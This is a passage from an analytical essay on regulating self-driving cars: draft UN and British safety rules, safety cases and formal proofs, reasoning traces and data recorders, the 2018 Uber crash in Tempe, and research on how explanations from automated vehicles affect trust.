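- a safety management system, which is a set of audited procedures for handling safety throughout the driving system's life;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system carries no unreasonable risk;
- monitoring of the cars in service, with reports to the authorities;
- a data recorder in every vehicle.

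According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the first three of these than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach suits a system that will meet far more situations than anyone can stage on a test track, but it makes approval depend on how well officials can judge an argument.

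UN News reports that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic law through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. China has presented one way to do this to the UN working party. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the method uses 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, and holds automated cars to the same rules as human drivers. The criteria don't settle what a car should do when it can meet one only by failing another, such as when passing a slow cyclist means crossing a solid line.

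AUTOCRYPT describes a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries, but that doesn't determine how a car should divide harm once a crash can no longer be prevented. European Union law is more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a system that faces an unavoidable risk to human life to disregard people's personal characteristics, much as the German statute does, as Comenius Blog's *Top priority* explains.

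### Britain's draft safety principles

In Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out a draft statement with ten principles, and the consultation on it closed on 9 September 2026. Parliament has to approve a statement before it takes effect, and the government expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

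The draft requires self-driving cars to be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. It decided against a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions, partly because small early deployments wouldn't produce enough data to check one. The principles describe behaviour instead. For example, a car should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, adapt to the weather and behave predictably.

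Participants in public workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and a proof would need a more exact standard. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted automated cars to beat a response time of 1.6 seconds, which they said courts consider reasonable for a human driver. Suppose an engineer specifies 1.6 seconds as the maximum response time. At 50 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s², a car that responds in 1.6 seconds stops in about 36 metres, and one that responds in half a second stops in about 21. If a child steps out 25 metres ahead, the car with the slower response could hit the child and still provably meet this version of the standard.

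The sixth principle concerns the division of risk. Cars should improve road safety for everyone, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Take the two earlier options for a car between a cyclist and a truck, and suppose that careful human drivers in the same place create a risk of 5 for the cyclist and 3 for the passenger:

| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total |
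|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Option 1 | 6 (up 20%) | 1 (down 67%) | 7 |
| Option 2 | 4 (down 20%) | 4 (up 33%) | 8 |

Both options raise somebody's risk. Option 1 lowers the total but raises the cyclist's risk, while option 2 protects the cyclist and leaves the total unchanged. Whether either increase is "disproportionate" depends on a threshold that the draft doesn't contain. It also depends on whether risk is assessed over a single manoeuvre or a year of driving, in which increases and decreases might cancel out. Once somebody sets the threshold and the timescale, a planner could enforce the principle, at least for the risks it estimates.

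The draft leaves out explainability. In the call for evidence, the government had proposed excluding three possible principles: explainability, cyber resilience, and the ability to drive without human monitoring. According to the Department for Transport's summary, 61 people and organisations responded to this proposal; 61% agreed, 26% disagreed and 13% didn't know. Because the question covered all three principles together, we can't tell how many respondents wanted to leave out explainability itself. Those who wanted to include it argued that people need to understand why a car behaved as it did in order to trust it, and that leaving it out could weaken ethical oversight of safety decisions.

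The government still thinks other parts of the framework can deal better with explainability and cyber resilience. It points to a separate document that describes its emerging approach to cyber security, but it doesn't say which part of the framework would cover explainability.

The exclusion is defensible because the statement exists to test how a car drives, and a car that can't explain itself may still drive carefully. But the department also expects the principles to help officials judge a collision after deployment and decide on sanctions. The car's reasons matter for those decisions because it may make exactly the same movement whether it swerves to avoid a child or a shadow.

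### Where a proof fits in a safety case

The safety case is the part of the draft UN rules where a formal guarantee would be most useful. It consists of claims, arguments that connect them, and evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, calls it the "center of gravity" of the draft.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to argue that its car's lane changes carry no unreasonable risk, and that the decision rules are the ones from the example of the missed motorcyclist. The argument might break down like this:

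| Claim | What a proof can contribute | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The rules never select a lane change when the facts place an object within 10 metres | A proof covering every scene in the model | Evidence that the car runs the verified rules |
| The facts include nearly every such object | Nothing | Perception tests across the operational design domain |
| 10 metres is enough | A theorem about safe distances | Measured braking, and limits on what others will do |
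| The car carries out the chosen manoeuvre | A proof about a model of the controls | Track tests, including on wet roads |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing | A decision by someone with the authority to make it |

The first claim can be true while the third is false. If a motorcycle is 12 metres behind in the next lane and travelling 8 m/s faster than the car, it will draw level in 1.5 seconds. The rules permit the lane change because the motorcycle is more than 10 metres away, and the proof remains valid even though the car cuts in front of the rider. Writing the claims out separately at least makes this mismatch easier to find.

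Some of the British respondents objected that the government would rely too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases without enough independent scrutiny. If a safety case includes a machine-readable proof, the regulator can run its own checker on it instead of trusting the company's account of the result. Repeating the company's road tests would be much more expensive. The regulator still has to read the specification and compare the model with the car, but those are smaller jobs than examining every rule.

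Proofs are also relatively easy to repeat after a software update. Several respondents wanted the principles to cover updates and re-authorisation after major changes. One set of Waymo's school-bus failures, for example, began with an update. For a car with written rules, an engineer could rerun all the proofs before each release, although an update to the perception software would also require new perception tests.

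It is less clear how much weight officials will give to a proof. The UN forum is preparing guidance on matters such as how to structure a safety case, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission paper from October 2026 lists safety-case suitability testing and evidence generation among the subjects that need further work. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework.

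AUTOCRYPT notes that the approval rules set a level of performance without prescribing how to build the system. A manufacturer with a learned planner and no written rules can therefore apply for approval using other evidence. This seems right, since a car with an excellent safety record shouldn't be refused approval because its planner is hard to read. A developer therefore gains from readable rules only if they make the safety case cheaper or more convincing.

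### What a trace adds to tests and monitoring

A trace covers one decision, so it can't support a general claim by itself, but it can show whether a test result means what it appears to mean.

A car could pass an approval test by stopping when a child-sized dummy moves into the road, even though its trace contains `static_obstacle(o12)` and no fact about a pedestrian. The car stops because the dummy is already in its lane, and it would do the same for a cardboard box. Since it doesn't classify the dummy as a child, it also doesn't predict that the dummy might keep moving. An official who sees only the pass might conclude that the car slows early for children near the kerb. Sidley reports that, under the draft, authorities may require demonstrations, audits or additional testing, so an official who sees the trace could ask for a second test with the dummy at the kerb.

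Traces could also help check the safety case after approval. The UN rules require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Most British respondents who discussed incident reporting also wanted companies to report near misses, but some industry respondents considered such measures neither useful nor practical for evaluating a driving system.

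Traces would be a more exact measure than near misses. Whenever the car changes lanes because there is "no evidence" of anything in the next lane, the company can check what the sensors detected a second later. If a motorcycle then appears 4 metres away, and it couldn't have got there in a second, the earlier facts must have been wrong. If the safety case assumes 10 such errors per million lane changes and the fleet records 40, the assumption has failed, even if nobody has crashed. The count would still be too low, because it leaves out every motorcycle the sensors never detected.

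### From recorder data to a finding of fault

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the UN data recorder logs timestamped events, such as the driving system switching on, leaving its operational design domain or starting a fallback response. It also stores continuous motion and sensor data when triggered by something like a collision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group on recorders has agreed to make camera images mandatory.

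These records of events don't give the reason for a decision. An image can show that a motorcycle was in plain view, but not whether the software detected it or, if so, which rule the software applied.

Some legal questions can be settled from a record of events, without knowing why the car acted as it did. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that the recorder can confirm who was in control at the time of a crash. In Britain, if the driving system was in control, the company that answers for the vehicle would be legally liable, rather than the person on board who can take over the driving.

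Preventing the next crash usually takes more information than a recorder of the UN kind provides. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Such a recorder would have shown that the car was driving itself, hit her at 39 mph, and had hardly slowed down.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which published its report in 2019, had much more detailed data. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the tracking history it needed to predict her path. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, because Uber had designed it not to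 overreact to false alarms.

The car had time to stop. It was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 37 metres to stop.

Uber's car didn't run on a logic program, but one can write rules with a similar omission:

```
may_enter_lane(O) :- pedestrian(O), at_crossing(O).
brake             :- may_enter_lane(O), within_stopping_range(O).
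```

Suppose investigators query why the program didn't brake for Herzberg. The trace would show that the program had no evidence that she might enter the lane, because it had no evidence that she was a pedestrian. An investigator might blame the perception software and stop there, but the trace shows only one of the failed conditions. If the investigator corrects the classification and runs the query again, the program still doesn't brake, this time because it has no evidence that she is at a crossing. The second query exposes a mistake in the rules that would have caused the car to hit her even with perfect perception.

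Investigating an incident is a very good use of a reasoning trace, because the investigator can separate a wrong fact from a wrong rule in minutes and then test a repair on the same facts. This works only if the company has stored the facts and the exact version of the rules, which the recorder's published list of contents doesn't include. Some British respondents asked for data that would let investigators reconstruct the "decision-making processes" behind an incident, and stored facts and rules would meet that request.

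Even a complete trace doesn't determine who is at fault. In the Tempe crash, people had to weigh the software's omission against several other facts. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

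An automated validator like the one Sartor and Wyner propose could check whether the car broke a traffic rule, but not whether a competent company would have foreseen that people cross roads away from crossings. That seems obviously foreseeable, but a court might well excuse a company for failing to account for something rarer, such as a person crossing on stilts.

### Earlier proposals for transparency

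Some earlier proposals came closer to calling for reasons. In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission issued *20 Recommendations* on connected and automated vehicles. These included making algorithmic decisions less opaque and designing interfaces that account for real users' traits, such as inattention, fatigue and a tendency to misuse the system.

The 2021 standard IEEE 7001 defines testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for each of several groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At level 3, users must be able to get a brief explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4, they must be able to find out what it would do in a given situation. A system based on s(CASP) is well suited to meeting both requirements, since it can produce a trace for level 3 and run a query on changed facts for level 4. The standard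 is voluntary, and a high level means that a system gives certain kinds of explanation. It doesn't measure the quality of the system's decisions.

The International Telecommunication Union's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022) specifies data for judging a car's driving after the event, and focuses on the system's outputs and their outcomes. A near miss would count against the car regardless of the reasoning that led to it. The UN recorder is closer to this approach than to the higher levels of IEEE 7001.

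Outcome data apply equally to every design, including a learned planner whose written reasoning may have little influence on its path. A regulator that required reasons from every manufacturer would need a way to tell the faithful ones from the rest. It could sensibly require outcome data from everyone and accept reasoning traces only from systems that pass a test of faithfulness.

### What explanations do for passengers and pedestrians

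Passengers have less use for a trace than investigators do. Someone in a driverless taxi can ask it to stop, complain afterwards or choose another company next time. An explanation helps if it better informs these choices, and one that reassures the passenger may not do that.

Experiments show that the wording of an explanation affects how people drive. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Messages that described only the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. Messages that gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", led to better driving, and people preferred them. Giving both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. The participants were drivers who could act on the messages, so the safety benefit doesn't carry over to passengers who have no controls.

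In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Daniel Omeiza and colleagues had 39 people in an immersive simulator hear either specific or vague explanations from a car whose perception system made varying numbers of mistakes. Participants felt safer with specific explanations when the mistakes were few, but became more anxious when specific explanations revealed the mistakes. That anxiety may have been appropriate, since the car was misperceiving the road. A company that judged its explanations by how calm they kept passengers would have a reason to remove the details that exposed errors.

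The largest of these experiments, *What Did My Car Say?* (Robert Kaufman and colleagues, 2025), had 232 participants and varied whether the car's explanations contained errors. Errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. They also lowered people's ratings of how well the car drove, although the driving was identical.

People were therefore using the explanation as evidence about the driving, which is reasonable if the explanation is faithful. If it isn't, a mistake in it may reveal nothing about the driving, and a fluent explanation may hide a bad decision. The experiment didn't test the second possibility directly, but it gives some reason to worry about over-trust.

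A faithful trace doesn't remove this worry, because the car may still have missed a motorcycle. The car could report that it has detected nothing in the next lane, rather than that the lane is clear, but few passengers would be likely to notice the difference after a hundred uneventful trips.

Pedestrians and cyclists never see the trace, and they usually need to know what the car will do next. Under the fifth British principle, cars should behave in a way that other road users understand and signal their intentions clearly. External displays are one way to do this, but people can come to rely on them too much. Kai Holländer and colleagues tested this in virtual reality in 2019, showing some participants displays that gave wrong information. Participants trusted the car highly from the start. Their trust fell sharply after wrong information but recovered very quickly, which would leave them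 poorly protected if the display failed again. The study had only 18 participants, too few to establish how common this would be on real streets.

After a collision or a frightening close pass, a cyclist may want an explanation as much as an investigator does. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft UN guidance under which recorder data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. The vehicle's own display need only show when the driving feature was switched on and off. A cyclist would have to find out why the car passed at 1.1 metres from the company, or from an authority or court with the power to demand an answer.
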